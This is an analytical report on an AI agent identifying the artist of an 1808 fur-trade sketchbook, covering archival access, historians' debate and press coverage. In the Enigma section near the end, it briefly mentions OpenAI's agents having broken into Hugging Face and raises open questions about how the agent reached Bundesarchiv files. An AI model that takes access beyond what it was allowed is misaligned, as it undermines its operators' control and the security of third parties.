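Archives affected the result through what they had put online, well before anyone thought about the catalogue. By the time Humphries tested Astra, Yale had put the whole sketchbook on its website, so he could direct the model to it. Chabot's diary was still on microfilm, and the model could not access it.

In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, the historian Benjamin Breen (2026) had recently suggested what makes a historical problem suitable for AI models. This case barely meets his criteria. Experts should already have identified the problem, and the data needed to answer it should be fully digitised and accessible. The work should suit the models' strengths, such as reading several languages or searching across specialised fields. Breen thought it most important that somebody could clearly prove or disprove a proposed answer.

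The sketchbook meets most of these conditions, but the best evidence was not digitised. Astra still found it because a digitised document mentioned it. A model therefore seems able to find a promising source that has not been fully digitised, as long as some text online mentions the source and roughly describes it. To check the answer, someone still has to see the source itself, not just a footnote about it.

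This distinction matters to archives because describing a manuscript is far cheaper than scanning it. Scanning the diary would mean photographing roughly 162 pages, storing the images, and transcribing them if anyone wanted to search the text. An archivist could describe it in a few lines, giving the writer, dates, places he visited and people he travelled with. If an online inventory included the words "Canada", "1808" and "North West Company", a historian could find the diary without knowing Chabot's name.

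Relying on footnotes instead would be unwise. It was luck that Reboul cited the diary and that a model could read her thesis. An equally useful diary that no scholar has cited, in a collection with a vague inventory, remains as hard for an agent to find as for a person. If historians come to depend on agents, they may even look at such collections less often than they do now, because search results won't lead them there.

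The Ontario identification was harder to find than the diary because it appeared only in the exhibit in Thunder Bay. If the museum's website had included a photograph of the exhibit label, Humphries or Astra could have found the identification there. Museums produce many small findings like this one, which are useful to a few people but too slight for a journal article. The catalogue of the library that owns the object is a sensible place to record them. If curators routinely sent the library a short message and the library added a note, a finding could be public within weeks.

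### Real leads and invented ones

The work also shifts from the person using the model to archive staff. Astra's search led to a request for a reel of film, which staff had to handle. One such request is manageable, but at 22 minutes per problem, a single agent running all day could work through about 65. If each ended with a recommendation to consult a manuscript, one user would generate 65 requests a day, and a small reading room might be able to deal with ten. Historians would have more good leads than they could check, and archivists would do most of the checking.

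Some of the leads would also be false. In *The Presence of Absence* (2026), Lorna Waddington, a historian who has used generative AI in her research for two and a half years, describes getting both true and false leads from ChatGPT. When she asked for the publication date of *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book that appeared in Germany in 1938, ChatGPT named Julius Streicher as the author. Streicher had published the book, but Ernst Hiemer had written it. In the same session, ChatGPT referred her to an entry about the book in Joseph Goebbels's diary, which she checked and found to be real. In a later session, ChatGPT's answer was that Goebbels had never mentioned the book. In another, it gave her a link to a supposedly scholarly resource that turned out to be a neo-Nazi edition.

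Waddington stresses that the system was equally confident each time. She caught the mistakes because she knew the subject, and she thinks a student might well have missed them. She doesn't oppose the technology, which she says has led her to Japanese foreign ministry records she hadn't known existed. One historian's experience can't show how often such systems make mistakes or find useful records, and an agent like Astra, which opens sources while it works, may well do better than a chatbot answering from memory. But an archivist who receives a reference by email usually can't tell what sort of system produced it.

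The scale of the problem is better documented in published literature than in archives. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and found a sharp rise in references to nonexistent works after language models came into wide use. It conservatively estimated 146,932 invented citations in 2025. They were especially common in fields that had adopted AI quickly, and checks at preprint servers and journals caught only a fraction of them. The figure covers only citations in papers, so it doesn't measure how many letters archivists receive about imaginary records. But it shows that many researchers pass on references without looking them up, even in papers that carry their own names, and people who are only asking a question have less reason to check.

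An invented manuscript is also harder to rule out than an invented article. Journals publish lists of their contents, so a librarian can often establish in a few minutes that an article does not exist. But archives hold a great deal of material that nobody has listed item by item. To be sure that a folder labelled "correspondence, 1800–1810" does not contain the letter a reader has asked for, an archivist has to go through all of it, which can take longer than finding a letter that exists.

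The Chabot diary could easily have sounded made up. A French viscount's account of the Canadian fur trade, on microfilm in Ohio in a collection named after Lafayette, is the kind of thing a chatbot might invent. Astra's lead was more credible because it came with a footnote in a named thesis, which Humphries could read before he troubled anyone. As a courtesy, researchers following up a model's suggestion could look for a publication that cites the record or an inventory that lists it, and send that to the archive with their request. If they can't find either, they could say so and mention that a model suggested the record, so that staff can decide how long to search.

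### What archivists were already discussing

Archivists were working on these questions before Humphries published, though none of the following statements responds to the sketchbook. The closest in subject is *Archivists in the Loop* (Courtney, Farrell and Johnston, 2026), a report published on 6 November. It summarises a June meeting in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where thirty practitioners, scholars and technologists discussed how AI is affecting archival reference work. Reference work means answering enquiries and helping people find records, so it includes requests like the one Humphries made. The group also discussed how AI is changing what users need from the systems that give them access to collections.

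Larger meetings in the autumn had a broader agenda. In *Trust in the Loop*, McGregor and Keinan-Schoonbaert (2026), curators at the British Library, describe a September conference in Washington that drew a record 350 people in person and more than 400 online. They say its theme was how libraries, archives and museums can use AI in their services while staying trustworthy and accountable. That mostly concerns tools that institutions choose for themselves, but Yale and Cleveland State did not choose Astra. An outsider ran it on material that was already public, and as far as anyone has reported, the archives became involved only when Humphries asked for copies.

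The Trust in Archives Initiative, which held a symposium on 30 September, was more concerned with the records. Its announcement, *Archives & GenAI Symposium* (2026), lists authenticity, copyright, licensing and provenance among the questions that generative AI raises, and warns that genuine and synthetic records increasingly exist side by side. This is a risk for an attribution that depends on a diary, because someone could generate convincing images of a few pages and put them online, where an agent might find them.

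The Chabot diary is well protected against that suspicion. Reboul cited it in 2014, years before any AI model could have produced 162 pages of consistent handwriting. Cleveland State also has copies of the film that Humphries does not control, so anyone who doubts his reproductions can order their own. If a diary existed only as images on a website, an archive would have to show when it had made the scans and from what original, and many online collections do not display that information beside the picture.

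## Did historians accept the result as historical research?

In early accounts of historians' reactions, nobody disputes that Chabot made the sketchbook. Historians disagreed about how much it mattered that a machine had found his name, and whether finding it was the kind of work they do.

### The first reactions

Historians took the news calmly, according to 凤凰网's summary of the Business Insider interview. They asked Humphries how he had done the research, and they joked that "Chabot" sounds like "chatbot". Humphries began his December post by admitting that he had "sadly missed the pun". Some historians also pointed out that people could have done the same work, as Humphries had said in the interview.

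The questions about method were more useful than the jokes. For example, if Humphries had mentioned French exiles in his prompt, it would be much less impressive that Astra named Chabot in 22 minutes.

Mathematicians had reacted very differently to AI's progress in their field. 凤凰网 reports that some abused an Anthropic employee over a joke in a proof, and that the mathematician Steven Strogatz wept on the podcast *The Daily*. It adds that a little-known sketchbook matters far less than the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had announced a proof of the conjecture only days earlier. The sketchbook's lesser importance probably explains much of the difference in reaction. Hardly any historian had heard of it, and nobody had built a career on it. Historians might have been less relaxed if a model had settled a question they had argued about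 in print for decades.

This is weak evidence about the profession, though. The interview took place the day after Humphries published, and 凤凰网 names none of the historians it describes. The first people to respond to a newsletter about AI and history are also probably more comfortable with AI than most of their colleagues.

Historians in general were less friendly. In *How Do We Talk about LLMs?*, published in September on the Canadian history site Active History, Jim Clifford (2026) wrote that generative AI had caused "multiple fractures" in universities and among historians. He uses the tools himself but respects colleagues who refuse to, and he thinks sceptics had good reasons for their doubts. He recalls that in 2024 OpenAI claimed PhD-level intelligence for models that couldn't count the Rs in "strawberry", and professors regularly saw models invent citations.

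Clifford argues that a lot has changed since then, first with AI agents and then with the Fable and Astra models of mid-2026, but that these systems take time to learn and require expensive subscriptions, so "the vast majority of historians have not seen how they work". If that was still true in November, many people with opinions about the sketchbook had never used the kind of system that identified its maker. Some would underrate it for that reason, while others might overrate it because they had read about one striking success and had never seen an agent spend hours on a task and fail.

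Some senior historians had already started using AI. In *AI and the Historian*, Melissa Adamantidi (2026) interviewed John Lewis Gaddis, the Yale historian of the Cold War, who had brought it into both his teaching and his research. His example doesn't show how many others have done the same, but it shows that interest in AI extends beyond people who write newsletters about it.

### Is naming an artist typical of what historians do?

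In November, Humphries called the sketchbook a narrow example but "representative of the historical research process as a whole". Some people disagreed, and in December he addressed their objection without naming them. He considered it important because, if the sketchbook is an outlier, it provides little evidence about the future of the profession.

It's easy to see why historians would object, since most of them study why events happened, how people lived, or what a document meant to its first readers, rather than who made things. For many of them, Chabot's name would only be a starting point. They would want to know why the North West Company's partners took a French exile to their summer meeting, what he thought of the people he drew, and what he left out. Historians could defend several answers to these questions, and a single diary entry probably wouldn't settle them. Humphries did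 not ask Astra any question of this kind.

Humphries based his claim on the steps involved. Astra had to read through sources, form a hypothesis from limited evidence and argue for it. A historian writing about the causes of a war does all of this many times over. If the steps are the same, he can reasonably say that we can learn something about large problems from a small one.

The critics and Humphries mean different things by "representative". The critics are thinking of the questions historians ask, and Humphries is thinking of the steps they take to answer them, so both can be right. But a model that manages these steps on a small problem may not manage them on a large one. The sources for the sketchbook mostly agreed with each other, while a historian of a war has to deal with witnesses who lied, officials who destroyed papers, and earlier historians who were biased.

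Astra also did only the middle part of the work. Humphries chose the problem, knew that it had one right answer, and judged whether the model had found it. Choosing a question is a large part of a historian's skill, because a bad choice can waste years. This test doesn't show whether Astra could have picked the sketchbook out of the Beinecke's catalogue as worth investigating.

In December, Humphries answered his critics by pointing to the identification in Ontario. Zettek and Patterson, who were professional public historians, had worked on the same problem and followed a very similar course to Astra's. He concluded that the task might represent "at least a type of work that historians tend to do". This is a good answer to anyone who thought no working historian would bother with such a puzzle, but it is a much smaller claim than the one he made in November about the research process as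 a whole.

The Ontario case can't show that the task is typical. Humphries learned of it because Zettek, who had been working on the same sketchbook, wrote to him. Historians who would never take on such a problem had no reason to write. Humphries had also prompted the Ontario research himself by sending the drawing of the fort to Parks Canada. Zettek and Patterson's decision to pursue it is some evidence that the task is typical, but the two investigations don't show that historians in different places regularly encounter such problems.

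How much historians care who made a drawing depends partly on their jobs. A curator at a reconstructed fur-trade post has to write labels, and visitors like to know who drew the picture. A university historian might have printed the same drawing with the caption "artist unknown" and continued with the chapter's argument. Humphries is closer to the curators in this respect than most professors are, because his work on Alexander Henry's *Travels* was also about authorship.

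Someone could settle much of this by taking a hundred recent articles from history journals and counting how often each one depends on a question with a single findable answer, such as who wrote a letter, when a map was drawn, or whether two men with the same name were the same person. I would guess that few articles have attribution of this kind as their main subject, but that most have to do it several times along the way.

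An example from Clifford is better evidence for Humphries's view than the Ontario case. Clifford had spent almost a year using a computer to extract information from the Colonial Office List, a series of directories of British colonial officials, and was struggling to link the records of officials who had moved between colonies. When he explained the problem to Fable, it immediately suggested the short biographies at the back of the volumes, which begin in the late 1880s. He had never noticed them because he was so focused on the main sections.

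Clifford's subject, model and type of project all differed from Humphries's, but in both cases the model pointed a specialist to a source he had overlooked. Clifford's example is more informative than a second team's work on the same sketchbook would be, because the dispute is about whether the ability carries over to other problems. Two examples are a small sample, and both men chose theirs because they were impressive. Still, nearly all historical research involves finding the right source, and Humphries's claim looks fairly strong for that step, though neither example shows a model deciding what to believe when good sources conflict.

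### Does the comparison with mathematics hold?

Humphries also argued that experts in other fields had made the same objection and been wrong. When AI solved the first of the Erdős problems, a large collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, many mathematicians replied that professionals did not study conjectures of this kind. They dismissed warnings that AI might soon solve harder ones. Many programmers said that AI would only ever be good at boilerplate, code that varies little from one program to the next. About a year later, AI was solving some of the hardest problems in mathematics and finding flaws in basic software.

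He doesn't claim that history must go the same way. In his words, "There is nothing which says" that progress in more deterministic fields will carry over to the humanities. He seems to use "deterministic" to mean that an answer is definitely right or wrong.

The comparison is a good warning against complacency, because experts are often tempted to decide that whatever a machine has just done was never the real work. But Humphries picked two fields in which the sceptics turned out to be wrong. Sceptics have sometimes been right, at least for a while, as when Clifford remembers models that couldn't count the letters in "strawberry". We would need to count both kinds of case to know how much weight to give an expert's dismissal.

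The comparison is weaker as a forecast, because mathematical answers are easier to check than historical ones. A program such as Lean can check every step of a proof written in a suitable formal language. An AI system can therefore try thousands of approaches and discard the failures without taking up anyone's time, and its developers can use the successes to train the next model. No program can check whether Chabot drew Fort St. Joseph, so Humphries had to order copies from an archive and read them. Breen, too, thinks this difference is a key reason AI has advanced so much further in mathematics than in the humanities.

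Both sides would have expected Astra to succeed, so its success can't show which side is right. Naming the artist is a problem with one answer that somebody can check, so Astra should have been able to do it whether models are becoming good at research in general or only at problems of that kind.

A better test would use a question that no diary could settle. Researchers could ask a model and several historians of the fur trade why the North West Company's partners took Chabot with them, then have other historians grade the answers without knowing who or what wrote them. The graders would disagree with each other, so the test would need many of them. If they rated the model's answers as highly as the specialists', the critics' position would be much harder to defend.

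One of Humphries's own observations partly supports them. He suspects that Astra's riddling style comes from OpenAI training the model heavily on tasks like mathematical proof. In his experience, the writing gets strange when the model reports a result based on incomplete evidence, which he notes would be a warning sign in mathematics but is often normal in fields like history. If he is right about the cause, the model writes least clearly in the conditions historians often work in. But he calls his explanation an intuition, and he found the work underneath the odd prose sound every time.

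Mathematicians and historians also need different things from an answer. Humphries notes that Lean can verify the proof of the Riemann hypothesis even though human experts have yet to understand it. Mathematicians would like to understand the proof, but they can rely on the theorem in the meantime. A historian can't do much with an attribution whose reasons nobody understands, because other historians need those reasons to decide how far to trust it and whether it fits everything else they know. Even a better model would have to give its evidence in a form that people could read and argue about.

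Models can compete with historians even without proof, because historians have always accepted conclusions on evidence that falls well short of it. A model is useful if it makes as good a case as a competent colleague would, and Astra's circumstantial case for Chabot was about that good before anyone had seen the diary.

### From "unlikely" to "fast history"

Humphries changed his main claim twice in two weeks. On 24 November he thought it unlikely that a person could replicate what Astra had done. The next day, in the interview that 凤凰网 summarised, he said people could do it but would need years. By 7 December he knew two people had done it, and his argument was now about pace. He wrote that "the speed of AI is simply shocking".

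He changed his view, and had good reason to, because the Ontario identification contradicted his first claim but not the one about speed. A generous reader could say he meant speed all along, since nobody could replicate the search in 22 minutes, but his remark to TechCrunch about Reboul's thesis was about what historians in his field could find, not how long they would take.

He was also less enthusiastic about AI in the interview than his newsletter might suggest. 凤凰网 reports that he described himself as much more ambivalent about it than people imagine. He doesn't think it can take over everything historians do, and he won't use it for writing. He said he wanted to point out one thing it can do so that historians would know what was coming.

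Humphries is bolder in his newsletter than in the interview. In the subtitle of the December post, he asks how historians can keep up with agents that do years of work in minutes, and answers, "We can’t and we need to talk about that." The two positions are compatible, because a person can be uneasy about a technology and still think it powerful. But someone who read only the interview would get a rather different idea of his views from someone who read only the newsletter.

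How much faster Astra was depends on what we count. The table compares the Ontario research with Humphries's, using an invented figure of 200 hours for Zettek and Patterson's work.

| What we count | Ontario | Humphries and Astra | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calendar time to reach a name | about 23 months | 22 minutes | about 46,000 to 1 |
| Working time to reach a name | 200 hours (assumed) | 22 minutes | about 550 to 1 |
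| Calendar time to find and read the diary | more than 23 months | about 1 month | more than 20 to 1 |

"Years of work in a few minutes" matches the first row, which is the least informative because calendar time overstates the work done in Ontario. The last row is the fairest comparison of finished research, and being 20 times faster is still remarkable.

Speeding up one task also saves only the time that task would have taken. Suppose a historian takes five years to write a book and spends a tenth of that time on searches like this one. If an agent made those searches instantaneous, the book would take four and a half years, or two and a half if the searches had taken up half the time. The effect on the profession therefore depends on how much of historians' work resembles the sketchbook search, which is what Humphries and his critics disagree about.

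The interview and the December post are also hard to reconcile. In the interview, Humphries suggested that hardly anyone would spend years on a problem like this, but in December he argued that it was the kind of problem historians work on. Both can be true only if historians take on such problems when their job calls for it and otherwise leave them alone. In that case, without Astra there would usually be no search at all, and fast agents would mainly solve small mysteries that historians now leave unsolved. That would be good for knowledge and would threaten few people's jobs.

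People already working on such mysteries now risk losing the chance to announce their findings first. Zettek and Patterson lost that chance within about a month of Humphries giving the problem to Astra. Until recently, a curator with an unpublished finding on an obscure question could be fairly sure that nobody else would spend the time on it. Some curators will probably now publish short notes earlier, which would help other researchers but might also mean that they check their evidence less thoroughly.

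Humphries sees the Ontario case as part of a pattern already familiar in mathematics, in which people and AI systems work on the same problems independently and the AI systems finish first. Here the people finished first, because they had started almost four years earlier. His point about speed still holds, but a single problem on which neither side knew about the other is a weak test of which is faster.

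### The case for keeping the work human

The Royal Historical Society, a British learned society, published a fuller argument against handing historical work to AI two months before Humphries announced his result. Dave Hitchcock (2026) wrote *History is a human craft* for a series about AI and history teaching in British universities, so his concern was students. He thinks the core question AI puts to people is "would you like me to do that for you?" and that historians in classrooms should usually answer no.

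Hitchcock argues that historians have to decide what matters enough to include and how prominent to make it, and that no rule or algorithm can decide this for them. They make many of these choices while reading sources and writing, so they do much of their thinking through this work. A student who hands over the work hands over some of the thinking too. Hitchcock also doubts that the craft divides neatly into tasks, and compares it to carving, where nobody can say which stroke of the knife turned the wood into a carving. He doesn't insist that historians always work without technology.

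The sketchbook hardly affects this argument as it applies to teaching. Humphries had studied the fur trade for years and knew what a good answer would look like. A second-year student who got the name from Astra might not see why Frobisher's note mattered, or think to ask whether someone travelling with Chabot could have made the drawings. Clifford has the same worry, although he is much keener on the tools. He had replaced his course's research essay with a map project, thinking that students would learn something from making the map even if they used AI. Then AI agents became able to build the whole map, and in August he redesigned the course for the third time.

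The argument is less convincing for research. Humphries separated one task, the search, from the rest, and he could check its results without having done it himself. The search that led to the Chabot diary was obviously valuable, at least to someone who knew what to do with the result, although Hitchcock sees almost no value, and much danger, in automating basic parts of the process such as finding and analysing sources.

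Humphries lost something by not doing the search himself. A person who checks hundreds of names in old letters and journals learns who was in Montreal in 1808 and how they knew each other, and sometimes finds something more interesting than what they were looking for. Humphries learned little of that from a 22-minute search. The loss would matter more if he had been likely to do all that reading otherwise. He had already spent many hours with the drawings and went on to read the diary, so he did a good deal of thinking before and after the search.

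Hitchcock goes further and claims that language models "cannot and will never, by definition" grapple with the complexity of history. It is hard to see what evidence could count against a claim that is true by definition, so it is a poor guide to what models will be able to do. His point about responsibility is stronger. Historians owe their readers an honest account of how they reached their conclusions, and he objects that readers are expected to trust AI models without one. That objection has less force for the sketchbook, because Astra pointed to a dated diary entry and a footnote that anyone can look up to check that Chabot left for the interior with McGillivray.

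He also worries that companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek will control how people understand the past, and cites a model that won't answer a question about Tiananmen Square. OpenAI has no obvious interest in which traveller drew a fort on Lake Huron. It benefits when its model solves a mystery, though, and its president quickly praised this result. The danger is much greater with histories that governments and companies care about, where a model could leave out a source and few readers would notice.

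Hitchcock and Humphries agree more than the titles of their pieces suggest. Hitchcock thinks historians' best work becomes their "thinking on the page", and Humphries keeps AI out of his own writing. They disagree mainly about whether a historian can let a machine do the searching.

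## How accurately did the press report it?

Clifford thought that most historians had never seen a system like Astra at work, so many of them probably learned what it had done from news stories. The stories mostly got the outline right: a model had named Chabot in about 22 minutes, and a historian had checked the name against a diary. But they were much less reliable on how hard the problem had been, who had found it hard, and for how long.

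### How the story spread

Humphries published his post on Tuesday 24 November and announced it on X the same day. In the post, he wrote that the model itself "made a significant historical discovery", while on X he wrote that he had used the model to make one. By lunchtime in London the next day, Nield (2026) had covered the news for the technology site TechRadar in *ChatGPT-6.2 makes 'significant historical discovery' in only 22 minutes*. The headline accurately quotes the phrase "significant historical discovery" from Humphries's post.

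The Italian daily La Repubblica also ran an article on 25 November. A day later Tonto Brass (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ha risolto in 22 minuti un mistero storico*, summed up the news in two sentences for the community site hookii and linked to La Repubblica for the rest. Brass still mentioned that Humphries had verified the discovery with the travel diary, so lack of space doesn't justify leaving that out.

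The Greek technology site Techgear published one of the fullest early accounts. The aggregator iNewsgr took it from another site, Xblog, and carried it on the evening of 25 November as Techgear's *Το GPT-6.2 Astra βρήκε σε 22 λεπτά τον δημιουργό λευκώματος του 1808* (2026). The article draws on Humphries's posts on X and in his Substack newsletter, and does not indicate that Techgear spoke to him.

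Techgear did report that Humphries had given Astra a few instructions and some initial guesses of his own, and that the guesses turned out to be wrong. If anything, he steered the model away from Chabot. Techgear also reported his caveat that part of the model's reasoning remains a "black box", though the evidence for Chabot doesn't depend on that part.

Other details in the article are less reliable. Techgear counted four dated drawings, while the post has three. Humphries last edited the post on 25 November, so Techgear may have repeated a figure that he later corrected. Techgear also reported that extracts from North West Company documents, letters and notes, which historians had believed lost for decades, turned up with the diary. Those extracts could be the most valuable part of the find for people who study the fur trade. Radar Digital mentioned the company's papers the next day, but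 not that anyone had thought them lost. A second specialist could have told reporters whether the claim was right.

Business Insider interviewed Humphries by phone on 25 November. According to 凤凰网, which summarised the interview, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had reposted Humphries's announcement and praised the model for solving a "major historical mystery". Other people from the technology industry replied to Humphries's post on X with congratulations or amazement.

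Brockman's praise exaggerated the claim a little. Humphries had called the discovery significant, but he was referring partly to the diary, and he wrote that the sketchbook is "not a particularly well-known document". The Chinese adjective in 凤凰网's summary could equally mean "significant". If it does, Brockman may have taken Humphries's word for the discovery and applied it to the mystery, which hardly anyone had heard of.

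He also had an interest in the result, because OpenAI sells the model. OpenAI had let Humphries use it before its release, and readers ought to know that when the company's president celebrates what Humphries found. TechCrunch mentioned the early access, but Techgear, 凤凰网 and Radar Digital did not. The omission matters for the larger claim about what the model can do, because OpenAI chose who could make that claim first, but it doesn't weaken the evidence for Chabot.

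By 27 November, the Polish site Geekweek Interia had covered the story in *Tajemniczy szkicownik sprzed lat. AI odkryła autora w zaledwie 22 minuty*, which it also circulated under a headline about a 200-year-old mystery. TechCrunch then published its own interview with Humphries, which Ammon News reposted on 1 December.

TechCrunch rounded the time to 20 minutes and called the model "ChatGPT 6.2 Astra". Both details also appear in 24 Канал's *Найновіша модель OpenAI за 20 хвилин знайшла автора таємничого альбому 1808 року*, from Ukraine, and in TGRT Haber's *200 yıllık tarihi bir gizemi yapay zeka 20 dakikada çözdü* (2026), from Turkey, so those two stories very likely derive from TechCrunch's.

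By 2 December the news had appeared in at least ten languages, counting translations. As far as the sourcing can be traced, all of the coverage came from Humphries, through his posts or one of the two interviews, so the number of articles doesn't add to the evidence for Chabot.

### How the fuller accounts compare with the post

Humphries treated the identification as settled in his post. He wrote of Astra's prediction about the diary that "in the end, it did" prove the hypothesis. A hurried reader could miss that he had checked it himself. The table compares four later accounts.

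| Account | Astra's work in the 22 minutes | Diary check by a person | Certainty | People interviewed | Yale's position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Techgear | Named Chabot, recommended ordering the diary | Yes, in detail | Certain | None | Not given |
| 凤凰网, from Business Insider | Named Chabot | Not mentioned | Certain | Humphries | Had not acted, did not comment |
| Radar Digital | Named a probable maker, found the footnote | Yes, separate from the 22 minutes | "Probable", then an attribution | None | Catalogue not formally updated |
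| Ammon News, from TechCrunch | Named a "likely artist", found the footnote | Yes | Likely, then confirmed | Humphries | Not given |

Radar Digital gave the most accurate report, and on two points it was clearer than Humphries. It explained that the 22 minutes covered only finding a candidate and a way to check him, and that a person then had to consult the archives. It also described the result as an attribution. Its headline was less careful, saying that Astra "identifies author" and omitting the article's important qualifier, "probable".

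凤凰网's summary has a more serious gap because it omits the diary. Its readers learn that a model produced a name in 22 minutes and that a historian believed it, but they can't tell whether the result was checked or was a lucky guess. The omission probably happened in the summarising, because Geekweek Interia's article, which seems to draw on the same interview, describes the handwriting and the matching dates.

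Neither interview included a second historian, though Business Insider asked Yale for comment. Techgear reported that the discovery had surprised leading specialists whom Humphries contacted, but it didn't name them or say whether they had seen the diary or only heard the news from him. A reporter could have asked one of these specialists whether somebody travelling with Chabot might have made the drawings.

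No reporter seems to have contacted the places shown in the drawings either. One call to Zettek at Fort William Historical Park might have revealed the Ontario identification in November. The museum, in Thunder Bay, was a fairly natural place to ask whether anyone recognised the pictures, though reporters covering a technology story perhaps had no reason to think of it.

### Mistakes in retelling

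Geekweek Interia made several mistakes that changed the story. For example, it wrongly said that the footnote about the diary was in Humphries's own thesis. That would mean he had spent years looking for a source he had once cited himself, and that Astra had only reminded him of it.

The article also misreported who did what. The documents mentioned hundreds of people, but the Polish version described a list of hundreds that ChatGPT produced and somebody had to check, when Astra had given Humphries only one name. One sentence also says the model narrowed down the people who might have been in the sketchbook, which makes Chabot a subject of the sketches rather than their maker.

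*Остання модель OpenAI розкрила історичну таємницю* (Сизов, 2026), a translation of TechCrunch's story on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, contains stranger errors. TechCrunch had described Humphries as the historian who "tasked the model", but the translation says he developed it. It also says that he started working with "masters of law" several years ago, and has him praising a master of law's ability to read handwriting. LLM is the usual abbreviation for both a large language model and a master of law degree. It looks very much as if a program translated the story and nobody read the result.

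The mention of lawyers is odd enough that most readers will have guessed something was wrong. The claim that Humphries developed the model is a worse error because it is easy to believe. If he had developed it, he would have been vouching for his own product.

### Who called it "almost impossible"?

In a second headline, written for social media, TechRadar said Astra solved a puzzle "that experts described as 'almost impossible'". The wording suggests that several specialists had studied the sketchbook and more or less given up.

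The phrase probably comes from Humphries alone. In his post, he wrote that he had given the model "what I thought would be an impossible task", which was one historian's guess about what a model could do. The wording is even closer in Techgear, which reports his view that a person would find it almost impossible to reproduce the model's method.

If the headline came from that remark, it turned one expert into several and a comment about the method into a judgment about the puzzle. The second change matters more, because Zettek and Patterson, the only other historians known to have tried the puzzle, had already solved it by a slower method.

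The specialists' surprise in Techgear's article doesn't make its headline accurate, because people can be surprised by the answer to a question they had never thought about. Replacing "experts" with "a historian" would have fixed half the problem. Nield may not have written the headline, since editors often write them.

### Was it a two-century mystery?

The sketchbook was 218 years old in 2026, so it was fair to call it a 200-year-old book, but many outlets said the mystery was that old too. Radar Digital wrote that it had gone unsolved for more than two centuries, and Brass called it two centuries long. Флячик (2026) went further in a headline for Ukraine's Channel 5, *GPT-6.2 Astra знайшла автора загадкових малюнків, над якими історики билися два століття*, writing that historians had struggled over the drawings for two centuries. 24 Канал captioned its picture as a riddle that historians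 could not solve.

Historians could not have struggled with the book for that long, because most of them could not have known it existed. It was apparently privately owned until Yale acquired it in 2020 or 2021. Researchers therefore had about four years to work on the puzzle before Zettek and Patterson solved it, and about six before Humphries published the answer.

The maker's name can't have been a mystery for two centuries. If Chabot made the sketchbook, he could have said so until he died in 1875, and his family or friends may have known for longer. The book became anonymous only when it passed to people who didn't know who had made it and couldn't ask, and nobody has established when that happened.

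There is no record of a long scholarly search for the artist, though earlier owners may have wondered, and a bookseller would have had good reason to investigate because a named maker usually raises the price. Techgear attributes the claim of two centuries to Humphries himself, so the exaggeration may not have started with reporters. In the post, though, he wrote only that the sketchbook had intrigued him "for years".

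The phrase is misleading because Astra outpaced one professor, not generations of scholars. He or she had worked on the problem for many hours over about four years, alongside other projects. Astra's result is still impressive, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can solve problems that historians as a profession cannot.

### After the Ontario identification

Humphries told the Ontario story on 7 December. All the articles compared here had appeared by 2 December, so their writers can't be blamed for leaving out Zettek and Patterson. It isn't clear whether any outlet has since updated its story.

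Radar Digital could correct its article by adding a sentence about the earlier identification and leaving nearly everything else unchanged, because it had reported what the model did and how Humphries checked it. 24 Канал would have to remove its caption, and TechRadar the words "almost impossible", because two historians had already identified the maker without AI.

Even a prompt correction would reach only some readers. If TechCrunch amended its article, the repost on Ammon News and the Ukrainian translation with the masters of law would stay the same unless somebody changed them separately. Techgear's article had spread to Xblog and then to iNewsgr by the first evening, so both sites would also have to make any correction.

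## What can AI do in other historical attributions?

The sketchbook is a single case, and Humphries picked it himself. Other researchers who tried AI on historical identifications in 2025 and 2026 got much more mixed results.

These attributions relied on two different methods. An AI agent like Astra looks for documents and connects them, and its evidence is the documents, such as the line in Frobisher's diary about Chabot leaving Montreal. Anyone who doubts the line can look it up and will soon notice if the agent misread or invented it. A trained comparison system works on images or writing. Its developers show it many examples until it can turn a face or a piece of handwriting into a list of numbers. It then scores how close two lists are and uses that score as evidence. Nobody can look up the score in an archive, so the main way to notice errors is to test the system on pairs whose answer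 people already know and count how often it is wrong.

### An Enigma message from 1941

An agent's best-verified success is a decipherment. That isn't attribution in the strict sense, but it called for the same kind of search.

During the Second World War, the German army enciphered radio messages on the Enigma, a machine that swapped each letter for another according to settings that changed daily. CryptoCellar, the website of the cryptology researcher Frode Weierud, describes a collection of these messages from June to October 1941, apparently all from the invasion of the Soviet Union. Weierud and his colleagues have broken nearly all of them. On 27 July 2026, *Overview of still unbroken 1941 Messages* (Sullivan, Ostwald and Weierud, 2026) still listed message 172, from 10 July 1941.

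The message has only 82 letters. CryptoCellar's *German Army Enigma Messages* gives shortness as one likely reason for the team's failures, which makes sense because their technique is statistical and a short message leaves little to count. The sender probably also used a different key from everyone else, since the settings in CryptoCellar's *German Army Enigma Keys* open most of that day's messages but not this one.

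GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model Humphries used, had broken the 1941 Enigma message by 24 September, when Breen wrote about the result. Readable German is almost enough to prove a break like this. An operator chose three wheels out of five, set them, and connected ten pairs of letters on a plugboard, which allows roughly 10²³ settings. If one in 10⁵⁰ random 82-letter strings would pass for German, a generous estimate even allowing for misheard letters, the expected number of wrong settings that produce German is 10²³ × 10⁻⁵⁰, or 10⁻²⁷. Anyone with an Enigma simulator can enter the settings and check whether the message decrypts to German. Smaller errors are visible too. In another 1941 message, the text turns to gibberish after the third group of letters because the next three groups are missing.

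Astra seems to have succeeded by noticing that more material was available. In July 2026 Weierud posted a notice about several collections of radio messages, some enciphered and some not, that had turned up in the Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archives. One came from the supply command of an SS division, and many of its messages were identical to ones on the team's list. A second copy of a message can be used to correct letters that a radio operator misheard, and an unenciphered message can supply words to look for in an enciphered one. The team had itself broken another stubborn message on 14 July after a find of this kind. Weierud thinks Astra came across the notice, which would then have served the same purpose as Reboul's footnote.

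It is less clear what Astra read after that. It cited two Bundesarchiv files that aren't on Weierud's website, though he confirmed that the references were correct. It also mentioned a private collection that he couldn't identify. He didn't know whether Astra had got into the Bundesarchiv's digitised holdings or found the files elsewhere, and he and his colleagues were still going through its logs. The case reminded Breen of when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nothing Weierud reports shows that Astra accessed anything it shouldn't have.

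This gap doesn't affect the decipherment, because the German text is right however Astra produced it. It would matter a great deal for an attribution, where the argument consists of its sources. If Astra had named Chabot based only on "a private collection", Humphries would have had no document to order from an archive.

### A French source for Newton

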